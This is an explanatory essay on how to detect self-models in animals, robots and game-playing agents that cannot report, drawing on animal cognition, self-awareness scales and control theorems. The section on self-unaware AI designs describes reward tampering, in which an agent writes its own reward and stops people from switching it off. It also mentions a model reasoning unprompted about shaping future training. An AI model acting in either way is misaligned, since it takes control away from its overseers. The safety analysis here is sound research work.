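# Detecting a self-model in animals, robots and game-playing agents that cannot be asked

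## What a self-model is and why it has to be detected without asking

A self-model is an internal representation of a system's own body, state, abilities or situation that the system uses to predict or to act. Adult humans have one and can describe it. Animals, robots and game-playing programs may have one too, but nobody can ask them, so the evidence has to come from experiments on their behaviour, measurements inside them, or a proof that they could not do what they do without one.

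Most of the vocabulary comes from a small invented game. It is played on an eight-by-eight board whose edges wrap round, so a figure stepping off the right side comes back on the left. Four identical figures stand on the board, and another cell is the goal. A program can press up, down, left or right. One figure moves in the direction pressed, while the other three each step in a random direction. Nothing in the picture shows which figure the program controls. If that figure reaches the goal within twenty moves, the program gets a point. The board then resets with new positions and a new goal, and the controlled figure is again chosen at random.

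The program is an *agent*, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its observation is the picture of the board, the point is its *reward*, and one run from start to reset is an *episode*. The figure it moves is its *avatar*. The agent learns a *policy*, the rule that turns its observations, and any memory, into actions. In *reinforcement learning*, a training procedure adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes this as a search through the space of possible policies. The agent's only feedback during that search is its reward, and it is never told that it has an avatar.

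An agent can score without learning which figure is its avatar. A blind sweep that enters a new cell at every move will hit the goal in 20 of 63 cases, or 32 per cent. But once an agent knows its avatar, it can reach any cell in at most eight moves, so it can use a few moves to identify the avatar and still score nearly every time. It does this by comparing its presses with the figures' movements. A figure moving at random matches a given press one time in four, so after *k* moves the probability that each of the three impostors has failed to match at least one press is (1 − 4^(−k))³. This is 42 per cent after one move, 82 after two and 95 after three. The agent is exploiting *contingency*, the statistical dependence of its observations on its actions.

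Some agents also learn a *world model*, a representation of their surroundings that lets them make predictions. A *forward model* predicts what the agent will observe after an action, and an *inverse model* infers the action that produced an observed change. Both are uncertain on the first move of an episode. After a press of "left", the best forward model can give each figure only a 7 in 16 chance of going left (a 1/4 chance that it is the avatar, plus a 3/4 chance that it is not, multiplied by the 1/4 chance that it goes left anyway). If the four figures then go four different ways, the inverse model cannot identify which press it was. Once the agent has learned this fact about itself, which figure it controls, the forward model can predict that figure's step with certainty and the inverse model can infer the press from that step.

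An agent that remembers this fact and uses it to choose its actions has a self-model, though a minimal one that doesn't represent its body, abilities or history. Richer self-knowledge needs separate tests. The agent doesn't need an explicit forward model for this, and a policy with some memory may be enough.

### Information, use and experience

The definition requires that the agent use the information. Suppose a researcher finds a number inside the agent's network that tracks which of the four figures is the avatar. The number may be a by-product of other computations that has no effect on later ones. To find out, the researcher can overwrite it mid-episode so that it points to figure 2 instead of figure 3. If the agent then presses the keys that would bring figure 2 to the goal, it was using the number. If it carries on as before, the network contained the information but the agent wasn't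 using it.

Machines commonly contain information about themselves that doesn't affect what they do. *AI Awareness*, a review of the field by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), describes a self-driving car with a subsystem that monitors its operating parameters and reports errors but cannot change how the car drives. The car contains plenty of information about itself, but a fault log of this kind is not a self-model by the definition used here.

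The reverse mistake is to credit an agent with a self-model because it behaves as if it had one. If the avatar is red in every training episode, the agent can score perfectly with the rule "bring the red figure to the goal". This rule doesn't represent which figure the agent controls. If a different figure is red in a later test, the agent will keep trying to steer it, even if it doesn't respond. Much of the work in designing behavioural tests is ruling out such shortcuts.

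Neither the overwriting experiment nor any other test of a self-model's presence or use can show whether the agent has subjective experience. Li and colleagues also distinguish a computational self-model from subjective self-awareness, and they consider it difficult, if not impossible, to prove that an AI has a further layer of experience. Someone who holds a theory on which self-models produce consciousness could take a positive result as evidence of consciousness, but that conclusion would depend on the theory.

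Animal researchers have faced this problem for longer. In their review, Li and colleagues note that pigeons will seek out information that makes a hard discrimination easier, which may mean that they monitor what they know. Without self-reports, that conclusion depends on how one interprets the behaviour. The review also calls it questionable to rely entirely on the mark test, in which an animal carries a mark that it can see only in a mirror.

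### Why someone would want a system without self-knowledge

Part of the interest in detecting self-models comes from people who would like to build AI that has none, because they worry about the plans a self-model makes possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes one such plan, reward tampering. An agent that understands how its training works may notice that each of its past successes put a high number in a certain memory location. It may then conclude that writing the number itself would get it more reward than any task, and that it should stop people from switching it off. To reach that conclusion, the agent has to know a good deal about computers, and also that it is a program running on one.

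In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed leaving out that last piece of knowledge. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would learn to predict missing stretches of data, say from the whole internet, and its world model would contain no entity specially flagged as the system itself, its parts or its consequences. Byrnes counts an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent as self-aware because it has a special concept of its own actions. To get a cure for cancer, a user would have the oracle output the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years.

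The flag matters more than the information. Byrnes imagines the oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico and reading news stories about an AI project on that machine. It could learn everything in the stories and still not conclude that it is the project, just as the agent on the board can know the position of figure 3 without knowing that figure 3 is the one it moves. Byrnes thought manipulation and self-preservation were out of the question for such a system. He described the post as preliminary brainstorming and replaced it later the same year with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019). He afterwards added a note to the replacement saying he was no longer enthusiastic about the direction.

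In the same year, *Thoughts on Human Models* by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) made a related argument about knowledge of people. If an AI that does not model humans designs a city's transit system, experts' approval is fair evidence that the design is good. If the AI does model humans, it may have fitted the design to what experts approve of. The argument also applies to tests for self-models, since a system with no information about its testers cannot shape its behaviour to suit them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment to be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. They also admit that it is hard to keep out all information about people, because even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. And an environment without people still contains the agent's own actions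 and their results, so removing people does little to prevent the agent from forming a self-model.

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes "STEM AI", a proposal to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a network computes, to make sure that the model was not thinking about anything outside that sandbox. Hubinger points out that the sandbox alone is not enough, because a model that considers only what is inside it could still create other models that consider what is outside. A practical difficulty is that the proposal assumes a tool that can certify the absence of a certain kind of thought, so anyone using it must be able to detect a self-model in a system that was never taught to talk about one.

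The "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues is the most developed of these designs. Its world model generates causal theories to explain data, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that such a system has no situational awareness (knowledge of its own place in the world) and no persistent goals, because it keeps no internal state between queries. An agent normally carries such a state from one moment to the next, and it stores the agent's goals and defining attributes. The Scientist AI starts afresh each time, so two identical queries get the same answer. The paper acknowledges that a hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of the question. To prevent this, the question can leave out the AI or stipulate that the AI has no connection to the world.

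By July 2026 the argument had changed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows its Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers but requires that it have no stake in them. Training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and that nothing after deployment ever helps to select one Predictor over another. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by a product *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training loss and *C* is the factor by which training might increase that share. Neither term includes self-knowledge, so if the assumptions hold, the bound would stand even if the Predictor had a detailed model of itself.

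That makes self-ignorance somewhat less necessary, at least for systems that only predict. It doesn't help with the game-playing agent, because reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the consequences of its actions, which consequence-invariance forbids. Bengio and colleagues concede that even the Predictor's unverbalized internal representations could hold beliefs that its explanations leave out.

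### Self-knowledge that nobody taught

The main objection to all plans for a self-unaware system appeared in the comments on Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. One commenter agreed that an oracle ignorant of itself would probably be safe but denied that anyone knew how to build one. A system can often predict the world better if it represents itself as something that affects the world, so training for good prediction may produce a self-model whether or not the designers want one. The commenter expected this to happen in two of Byrnes's three examples and saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system would be self-unaware. Byrnes conceded that even the remaining example, an idealised predictor that searches through all computable hypotheses, was not obviously self-unaware, because the predictor it selects might have a self-model even if the search procedure has none.

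The strength of the objection depends on the data. A predictor trained once, on records made before it existed, finds no effects of its own in them, but a successor trained on records that include the predictor's published answers does. Cleaning the data is hard. Another commenter had worked at an advertising-data company that scrubbed its customer records to the legal standard and later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people. For agents that act, the objection is close to decisive. The agent on the board earns its reward by finding out which figure it moves, so training pushes it towards the knowledge in question. Byrnes conceded this in a footnote, which says that a self-unaware agent would immediately begin to model itself. Language models at least leave a written trace of such knowledge, unlike an agent that only presses four keys. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers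 How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a post from the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that the model reasoned unprompted about how its actions would shape future models.

Another objection in the same thread was that self-ignorance would not guarantee safety. Byrnes replied by distinguishing optimisation that repeats whatever has happened to work, as in a population of bacteria, from the human ability to find an action in advance by thinking through its real-world effects. Only the second seemed unusually dangerous to Byrnes, and it needs a world model that includes oneself. When Byrnes asked for a counterexample, the commenter imagined a program whose only objective is to fill memory with zeros. It stumbles on a security hole, then on the network, jams the world's communications and eventually generates radiation that kills all life on Earth,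 without ever having represented itself. The commenter admitted that this would take a great deal of luck. Still, finding no self-model in a system would rule out one route to harm but not others.

### Evidence from a system that cannot report

A *domain-restricted system* is an AI trained on one limited subject or environment. It has little or no information about people and usually no language to answer questions with, which leaves three sources of evidence.

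The oldest method is to observe behaviour under controlled changes. An experimenter can switch the agent's control from figure 3 to figure 1 halfway through an episode and count the moves before it adjusts, or show the agent recorded movement that looks right but does not respond to its presses. This method needs no access to the system's internals, so it works on apes as well as programs. Its weakness is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as with the red figure.

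When the agent is a program, a researcher can also record the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs, and train a *probe*, a small classifier, to identify the avatar from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as overwriting the relevant activations or disabling the part of the network that produces them.

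Mathematical argument can sometimes settle a question without an experiment. When the board resets, the agent cannot tell from the picture which figure it controls. It can learn this only from how the figures move after its presses. So if an agent makes a few exploratory moves and then brings the right figure to the goal by the shortest route, episode after episode, it must be using the relation between its presses and those movements, whatever its network looks like. The proof does not show where the agent stores this information or whether the information would help it on a different board.

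## Choosing which kind of self-knowledge to test for

An agent that can find its avatar on the board may know nothing else about itself. It may not keep a record of how often it loses or know that the game stops after twenty moves. So a tester has to decide, before running a test, which piece of self-knowledge would count as a positive result. Many lists of candidates already exist. In *Levels of consciousness and self-awareness* (2004), the psychologist Alain Morin compared nine models of levels of consciousness and complained that theorists were building new ones without reference to existing ones, and since then engineers have added more.

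### Scales for children and animals

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1988 that people have five kinds of self-knowledge, each based on different information. The *ecological self* is the individual located in its physical surroundings and acting on them, and knowing it requires only perception. The *interpersonal self* is the individual engaged with somebody else, and it depends on the emotional signals that members of a species exchange. The *extended self* consists of memory and anticipation. The *private self* appears when a child discovers that nobody else can access its experiences. The *conceptual self* is a person's idea of their own more or less permanent characteristics, and much of it comes from their society.

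*The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self* (Pointeau and Dominey, 2017) used this list, without the private self, as requirements for iCub, a humanoid robot. The robot stored a snapshot of its tabletop before and after each action and compared the two to learn what its actions did. Pointeau and Dominey included both a forward model of the robot's actions and a body schema, a map of its body, under the ecological self. A tester would want to distinguish these, since a robot can learn that pressing a switch turns on a light without learning how long its arm is.

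*Developmental Ecological Psychology meets organicist biology* recounts that the philosopher Marjorie Grene rejected Neisser's idea of separate selves altogether. A tester does not need to settle that dispute, because the test only has to distinguish the kinds of information, whether they belong to one self or to five.

Neisser's kinds are not steps, although some appear earlier in life than others. For steps one can turn to Rochat (2003), in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, where the illustrations come from what a child does in front of a mirror:

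- Level 0, confusion: the child takes the reflection for more of the surrounding world.
- Level 1, differentiation: the child picks up the perfect match between the movement it sees and the movement it feels.
- Level 2, situation: the child explores that match and treats the image as something out there, on a surface in front of its body.
- Level 3, identification: the child takes the image to stand for its own body, and reaches for a sticker that an experimenter has secretly put on its forehead.
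- Level 4, permanence: the child recognises itself in old photographs and films.
- Level 5, self-consciousness: the child considers how it appears to other people.

Rochat finds signs of Level 1 within a day of birth. Newborns turn towards a touch on the cheek more often when it comes from an experimenter's finger than from their own hand. Level 2 follows by two months, Level 3 at about eighteen months, Level 4 at around three years and Level 5 at four or five. Video experiments clearly show the gap between Levels 3 and 4. Three-year-olds tend to reach for a sticker on top of their head when they watch themselves live on a screen, but not when they watch a replay three minutes later. One three-year-old correctly named the girl on the screen as Jennifer, her own name, and then asked "but why is she wearing my shirt?"

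Rochat also places dogs, cats and monkeys at Level 0, because they threaten their reflections endlessly. Monkeys probably belong at a higher level. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (de Waal, 2019) reports that female capuchins made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflection than with an unfamiliar monkey, from the first exposure. This suggests that they didn't mistake the reflection for a stranger, though they may not have recognised themselves.

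De Waal proposes a gradualist scale on which every animal ranks above zero. Apes are at the top because they spontaneously explore and play with their reflections and care about how they look. Monkeys that use a mirror to find hidden objects are somewhere in the middle, and a robin that keeps attacking its reflection in a window is lower. De Waal argues that every animal needs some concept of itself, since a monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will carry its weight before it lands there. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the monkey may simply have learned which branches are too thin. Only a change in the monkey's own weight would show whether it takes that weight into account.

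Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, object that gradualism gives no ecological reason why a few species pass the mirror test while so many fail. They suspect that many of the failures are false negatives. De Waal asks for tests without mirrors, such as whether a macaque can tell a cursor it controls from one that moves by itself, but the steps of the scale are still reactions to mirrors. This is a practical problem for anyone testing machines, because most programs have never encountered a mirror.

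In *Self-Awareness Part 1*, Morin distinguishes kinds of self-knowledge by what they are about. *Public* aspects of the self are visible, such as body, appearance and behaviour, while *private* aspects are hidden, such as emotions and traits. *Meta-self-awareness* is awareness that one is self-aware. Morin also observes that every existing measure of self-awareness except face recognition involves words in some form, which is a problem for studying infants or animals.

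Kohda and colleagues use "private" in a different sense when they apply these distinctions to animals. They count a mental image of one's own face as private self-awareness, because an animal with such an image holds a representation of itself and does more than match the movement it feels to the movement it sees. Yet a face is about as public as anything on Morin's list. Morin's distinction concerns which facts an animal knows about itself, while Kohda's concerns how it stores them, so a test can settle one question without settling the other.

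The choice of scheme can determine how researchers interpret a result. Babies of five or six months look longer at film of another baby in the same outfit than at film of themselves. Rochat attributes this to familiarity with a face and denies that the babies know the face is theirs. Kohda and colleagues, however, treat a cleaner wrasse's different reactions to photographs of itself and of strangers as part of their evidence that the fish has a mental self-image.

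### Scales for machines

*Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2015) translates Neisser's five kinds of self-knowledge for engineers, defining five levels by what a system can learn about. A system with *stimulus awareness* knows what is acting on it now and can respond. One with *interaction awareness* can learn that its own actions provoke reactions. *Time awareness* covers the past and the likely future, and *goal awareness* covers the system's current goals and constraints. A system with *meta-self-awareness* can learn about its own levels of awareness and how it is using them.

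An agent that works out which figure on the board responds to its presses has interaction awareness. Stimulus awareness is too weak a criterion to be useful here, because a thermostat has it. Some of these categories match Neisser's only loosely. Goal awareness, for example, replaces his private self, for which the original example is a pain that only the person who has it can feel.

A condition that Lewis and colleagues attach to all five levels is more useful. The system must be able to obtain the knowledge while it runs. If engineers type the length of a robot's arm into its program, the robot is not self-aware in that respect by this standard, however well it uses the number. It still has a self-model. To find out whether the robot can also update that self-model, a tester can lengthen the arm and watch whether the robot's reaching changes.

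Lewis and colleagues use "private" in a third sense, for what a system learns from internal phenomena, for example through a battery sensor. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a system has "private self-awareness" unless its author defines the term.

Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, divide computations differently, into three kinds. C0 covers those that the human brain performs unconsciously, such as recognising a face. C1 is *global availability*, in which information becomes available to the whole system for recall, action and report. C2 is *self-monitoring*, in which a system obtains information about itself. These labels belong to a theory of consciousness, but a tester can use the functional definitions without adopting the theory.

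C1 doesn't require a self-model, because the globally available information may be about a fuel light or a goal cell. C2 does, but it is too broad to serve as a test criterion. Dehaene and colleagues use it to cover knowing the position of one's body, whether one knows something and whether one has just made a mistake.

Li and colleagues separate metacognition from self-awareness, which C2 combines. Their survey defines *metacognition* as monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, and *self-awareness* as representing one's own identity and limitations. *Social awareness* concerns other agents, and *situational awareness* concerns the surroundings. In their example, feeling the cramps of an empty stomach is self-awareness, while turning one's attention to the feeling and thinking that one is hungry is metacognition. The two are harder to separate in a machine. Li and colleagues list knowledge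 boundaries under self-awareness and confidence under metacognition, but an agent that declines a question because it expects to get it wrong would seem to show both.

Several schemes are specific to AI. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, adopts the four categories from Li and colleagues and sorts them by target: the model's own cognition, the model itself, other entities, and the rest of the environment. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) instead divides situational awareness into five progressive levels. At the first level, a system can identify itself as an AI or a language model. At the higher levels it can, in order, tell evaluation from deployment, understand its own training, reason about how its outputs will affect its future, and predict its own behaviour and limitations. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) also has five levels of self-awareness: having no internal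 model, reciting hard-coded facts about one's identity, accurately modelling one's current state, defending a continuous identity, and having full introspective access to one's own architecture.

Both of these scales suit systems that talk. A game-playing agent cannot identify itself as an AI, because it has no concept of one, yet it may well learn that its episodes end after twenty moves. That knowledge is a small piece of what *The Reasoning Trap* calls training awareness, which is two levels above the self-identification the agent lacks. A system can skip levels on the other scale too, since a programmer can give a simple program read access to all its own code without giving it an identity to defend.

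### Whether the levels form a ladder

If the kinds of self-knowledge formed a strict hierarchy, with each level requiring all those below it, researchers could run far fewer tests. Passing a test near the top would establish every lower level, and failing one near the bottom would rule out every higher level. Kohda and colleagues reason this way about animals, proposing that an animal with metacognition, or with a grasp of what others think, must have private self-awareness, though an animal may have private self-awareness without either.

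Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argue against ranking species on any single scale of consciousness. They would instead profile each species on five dimensions: richness of perception, richness of evaluation (how finely it registers good and bad), unity at a time, integration across time, and selfhood. The dimensions must be conceptually distinct, but they may turn out to be correlated. For instance, an animal could conceivably have a well-connected stream of experiences without being aware of itself as the subject of those experiences. Ruhr University Bochum's *How consciousness in animals could be researched* describes a scheme by Albert Newen and Leonard Dung with ten dimensions.

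In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) apply the idea of a profile to artificial systems. They add that an evaluation method must work at different scales, since tests on single drones reveal little about what a swarm can do.

Within the dimension of selfhood, however, Birch and colleagues do rank grades from lowest to highest. The lowest is registering a difference between self and other, which includes distinguishing changes caused by one's own movements from changes caused by events in the world. The next is awareness of one's body as a lasting object. The highest is awareness of oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences, distinct from other such subjects, which they consider a form of metacognition.

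An agent with no body or avatar might identify rocks from photographs. It keeps a running error rate for each type of rock, and when the rate is high, it declines to answer and takes a small guaranteed reward instead. It has a self-model because it acts on the error rate. It has C2 as Dehaene and colleagues define it, but it doesn't reach Rochat's Level 1 because it feels no movement that it could match to anything it sees. It has a little of what Birch and colleagues put in the highest grade of selfhood, and nothing of the grade concerned with the body.

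The agent can keep an error rate of its own without the ladder's lowest rung, knowledge of what it causes. A defender of the ladder could object that the agent has to know which answers are its own, but only its engineers need to know that. They connected the tally to the agent's output, and no other program's answers reach it. A tester can check this by feeding a second program's answers into the same channel. If the second program's mistakes raise the agent's error rate, and the agent starts declining rocks that it would have got right, it was tracking errors without knowing whose they were.

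Such a tally suggests that a machine can have a higher level of self-knowledge without a lower one. One could object that the tally is only statistics about a channel, and that real self-knowledge begins when the agent can tell its own answers from another's. But that definition would exclude a representation of the agent's own abilities that the agent uses to act. Nobody designs an animal to have one level without another, which is one reason to expect the levels to occur together more often in animals. Even in people they can occur separately, since Dehaene and colleagues hold that someone may be able to report information while misjudging how reliable it is.

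One level of self-knowledge sometimes does depend on another, but only because of the task. If the board has four identical figures, an agent can find out which one it is only by noticing the effects of its actions. If the game instead draws a ring around the agent's figure, an agent that has learned what the ring means can find itself before it moves.

Birch and colleagues suggest that if the components of perceptual richness turn out to be poorly correlated across species, it may be better to compare species on each component than on overall richness. The same reasoning applies to machines, because engineers can combine the components of selfhood in almost any way. A tester should therefore score each kind of self-knowledge in a machine separately and not add up the scores.

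### Five kinds and their criteria

The table below lists five kinds of self-knowledge that a system without language could show. It leaves out subjective experience. It also leaves out the interpersonal self, Rochat's Level 5 and social awareness, because they require more knowledge of people than a domain-restricted system has.

The table has no separate row for persistence, although Morin, in *Levels of consciousness and self-awareness*, picked out the perception of oneself in time as especially important. Any of the five kinds of self-knowledge can be short-lived or lasting, so a tester can check for persistence by repeating each test after a delay. Accuracy, which Morin also noted can vary, is worth recording too. For example, two agents may both find their avatar, but one may take two moves and the other nine.

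Meertens and colleagues distinguish a standing capacity for awareness from a state that a system enters at a particular moment. The criteria in the table are for capacities, so an agent that reliably finds its avatar passes, even though it starts each episode without knowing which object that is.

Studies of infants show how to test knowledge of one's body without words or mirrors. Rochat describes babies who were less inclined to reach for an object once experimenters had put weights on their wrists. They could still move their arms easily, but the weights made it harder to keep their balance as they reached forward. The object and its distance had not changed, so the change in behaviour had to come from the change in their bodies.

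The last row is the most open to dispute. A twenty-move limit determines how long the agent's present run will last, so it is a fact about the agent's own situation. But it is also a fact about the game, and *AwarenessBench* treats the environment as a separate target from the model itself. To test whether an agent knows the limit, an experimenter can put a small reward near the avatar and a large one far away. An agent that knows the limit should go for the large reward early in an episode and settle for the small one when too few moves remain. If the experimenter then shortens the episodes, the agent should learn to switch sooner.

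| Kind of self-knowledge | Observable criterion | Closest levels in earlier schemes |
|---|---|---|
| What I cause | The agent responds differently to changes that depend on its present actions and to recorded changes that look the same but do not. | Differentiation; interaction awareness |
| Which thing I am | When control passes from one look-alike to another without any visible sign, the agent soon steers the new one. | Identification |
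| What my body is like | After a change to its size, reach or weight, or the loss of a part, the agent's choices change to suit, even in tasks it has not practised since. | Ecological self; awareness of one's body as a lasting object |
| What I know or can do | The agent declines, checks or corrects the items it would get wrong more often than those it would get right, and an agent with different weaknesses picks out different items from the same set. | C2; metacognition |
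| What process I am running in | The agent's choices depend on a time limit, a reset, a quirk of the simulator or the difference between training and testing, and they shift when the tester alters that feature and leaves the rest of the task alone. | Context recognition; training awareness |

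## Whether a competent controller must already contain a model of itself

If every competent controller had to contain a model of itself, a tester could infer a self-model from a good score alone. Cyberneticians, control theorists and AI researchers have published theorems of roughly this kind since 1970, but most of them concern models of the world, and "model" can mean anything from a fixed habit to a table of probabilities. Whether such a theorem gives reason to expect a self-model depends on how it defines "model" and on whether the agent is part of what it has to model.

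### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes control with four sets of events. D contains the disturbances, S the states of the system under control, R the regulator's actions and Z the outcomes. A disturbance changes the system's state, the regulator acts, and the state and action together determine the outcome, z = ψ(s, r). In the paper's example, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The disturbances include the wind and the bird's angle of flight, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and a good outcome is a hit.

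They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). This is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out. A regulator is optimal if it makes H(Z) as small as possible.

Suppose an autopilot has to hold a boat over a dive site. A current pushes the boat one metre west, one metre east or not at all, and the autopilot can use a thruster or drop anchor. The table gives the boat's final position in metres east of the site.

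| Current | Thrust west | No thrust | Thrust east | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westward | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Eastward | 0 | +1 | +2 | 0 |

If the three currents are equally likely and the autopilot does nothing, the outcomes spread evenly over three values, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. If it always thrusts against the current, the boat always ends at 0 and the entropy is zero.

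The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state, h: S → R. To prove it, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to a different outcome z₂, where z₁ is at least as probable overall as z₂. Shifting a little probability in that state towards the action that leads to z₁ would make the distribution of outcomes more unequal and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. Therefore all the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them does not change the outcomes, and leaves exactly one action for each state.

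Here "model" means only that function. An autopilot that thrusts against the current has one, but so does an autopilot that always drops anchor, because a constant function is still a function. The anchoring autopilot meets every condition of the theorem without sensing the current. An autopilot that tosses a coin to choose between anchoring and the correct thrust is equally successful but has no such function. Conant and Ashby accept that regulators like this are not models and call them unnecessarily complex, so the "every" in their title is too strong even by their own definition.

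Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain must model its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations of their paper and notes that people still dispute what it shows.

### When a controller has to store what it has learned

John Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original proof gives the regulator the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. In the comments on his post, one reader objected to the entropy criterion because a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with rubbish would count as good, since the outcome is perfectly predictable. Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby only meant "good at keeping the outcome regular". Wentworth answered that one can construct an outcome whose entropy falls as utility rises, but conceded that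 the 1970 proof does not work with that construction.

Wentworth's own version has the information arrive in two instalments. The regulator first sees some data X, keeps a summary M of it, and later sees further data Y before acting. The result needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes the decisions with the highest expected utility.
- It has to carry M from the first instalment to the second.
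- M holds as little information as optimal play allows.
- Y can set many different tasks. For any two different conclusions that one could draw from X about the system, some value of Y calls for different play.

Under these conditions M must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's possible states given the first data. If two values of X give the same posterior, the best strategy is the same for both, so a minimal memory doesn't distinguish them. If they give different posteriors, the best strategy differs for some task, and the regulator can only choose a different strategy if M differs. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends a weaker version of Wentworth's theorem to outcomes that are partly random.

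The board game with four identical figures shows how this can yield a self-model. Suppose the goal stays hidden for the first three moves, while the agent watches how the figures respond to its presses. The posterior then gives equal probability to every figure that has matched all the presses so far, and zero to the rest. An optimal agent with minimal memory has to remember which figures are still possible, at least where this would change its press for some later board and goal. The unknown state of the system is which figure the agent controls. This is a fact about the agent, so by the theorem, it must have a self-model.

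In practice, the third condition is the weakest, because a network with spare memory could store the raw record of presses and movements and calculate its figure only once the goal appears.

### What a controller copies to cancel a disturbance

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976 for linear systems, is more specific about what the controller contains. Suppose the autopilot can measure only the boat's distance from the dive site, and each second it pushes the boat back by half that distance. If a steady current carries the boat one metre per second, the boat settles two metres from the site, where the thrust balances the current. A stronger response reduces the error but never removes it.

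The autopilot can remove this error by keeping a running number *m*, which it adds to the thrust and adjusts as long as the boat is off the site. The boat then settles exactly on the site, with *m* equal to the strength of the current. When the error is zero, *m* follows the same rule as a constant current, "next value equals present value".

If the current is tidal and rises and falls as a sine wave, this is no longer enough. When the boat is exactly on the site, the autopilot receives no error signal, yet the thrust has to keep changing, so the rhythm must come from inside the controller. A sine wave d measured at regular intervals obeys d(t+1) = 2 cos(ω) d(t) − d(t−1), where ω is the angle by which the cycle advances at each step. The controller needs two stored numbers that obey the same rule, so it has to copy the law that generates the disturbance, including its frequency. The height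 and timing of the tide don't have to be built in, because the controller uses the errors to adjust the stored numbers until they fit. It doesn't need a copy of itself, and with a current meter it wouldn't need the stored rhythm either.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates the principle to cover nonlinear systems as well as linear ones. It divides the whole system into an environment that produces disturbances and receives no input, a plant (here, the boat) and a controller. It assumes that the system always eventually reaches its target states and stays there, and that the controller then runs without reacting to the plant. The paper notes that noise can break the second assumption, because a controller that has to stay within a margin of error must keep responding.

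From these assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues derive a map from the states of the whole system to the states of the controller, such that the two change in step. The whole system includes the controller, so on their definition the controller models a system that contains itself. This self-modelling is trivial, because the map only picks out the controller's state from the state of the whole, and so for the controller it amounts to the fact that the controller is in the state it is in. To get a model of the environment alone, they need a further assumption, which they find hard to justify, that while the system is on target each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole.

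They then interpret the map in Bayesian terms. An observer can treat each controller state as a belief that the whole system is in one of the states compatible with that controller state. These beliefs change consistently over time, but not in response to observations.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop most of these assumptions. They define a set of good states for the agent and environment together, and call the agent a good regulator if the coupled system, once in some non-empty subset of those states, never leaves that subset. They prove that an observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief about the environment, and that these beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and senses.

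The result also covers an agent that regulates only its own internal state, such as an animal keeping its body temperature steady. But in that case Virgo and colleagues still derive a model of the environment, so successful self-regulation doesn't guarantee a self-model. Their theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can credit it with one unchanging belief, that the door is where it should be. They accept that this model is trivial and that models in general depend partly on the observer. A tester who used "model" in this sense would get a positive result for every object that does its job.

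### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

More recent theorems assume agents that can handle many tasks, which excludes single-purpose devices such as doorstops. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a doctor sorting patients by risk. They assume that the agent can adapt to a large set of changes in the environment when told what has changed, for instance that the patients on a new ward have all had a certain treatment. If the agent always decides optimally, then for almost all such tasks its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its success. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. The proof mixes different changes in varying proportions and finds the proportions at which the best decision switches.

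Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not affect the environment, and they leave out changes to the decision itself. These restrictions exclude most of what an agent could learn about its own effects. The researchers adopted the first restriction mainly to simplify the proofs, and they expect that they could relax it.

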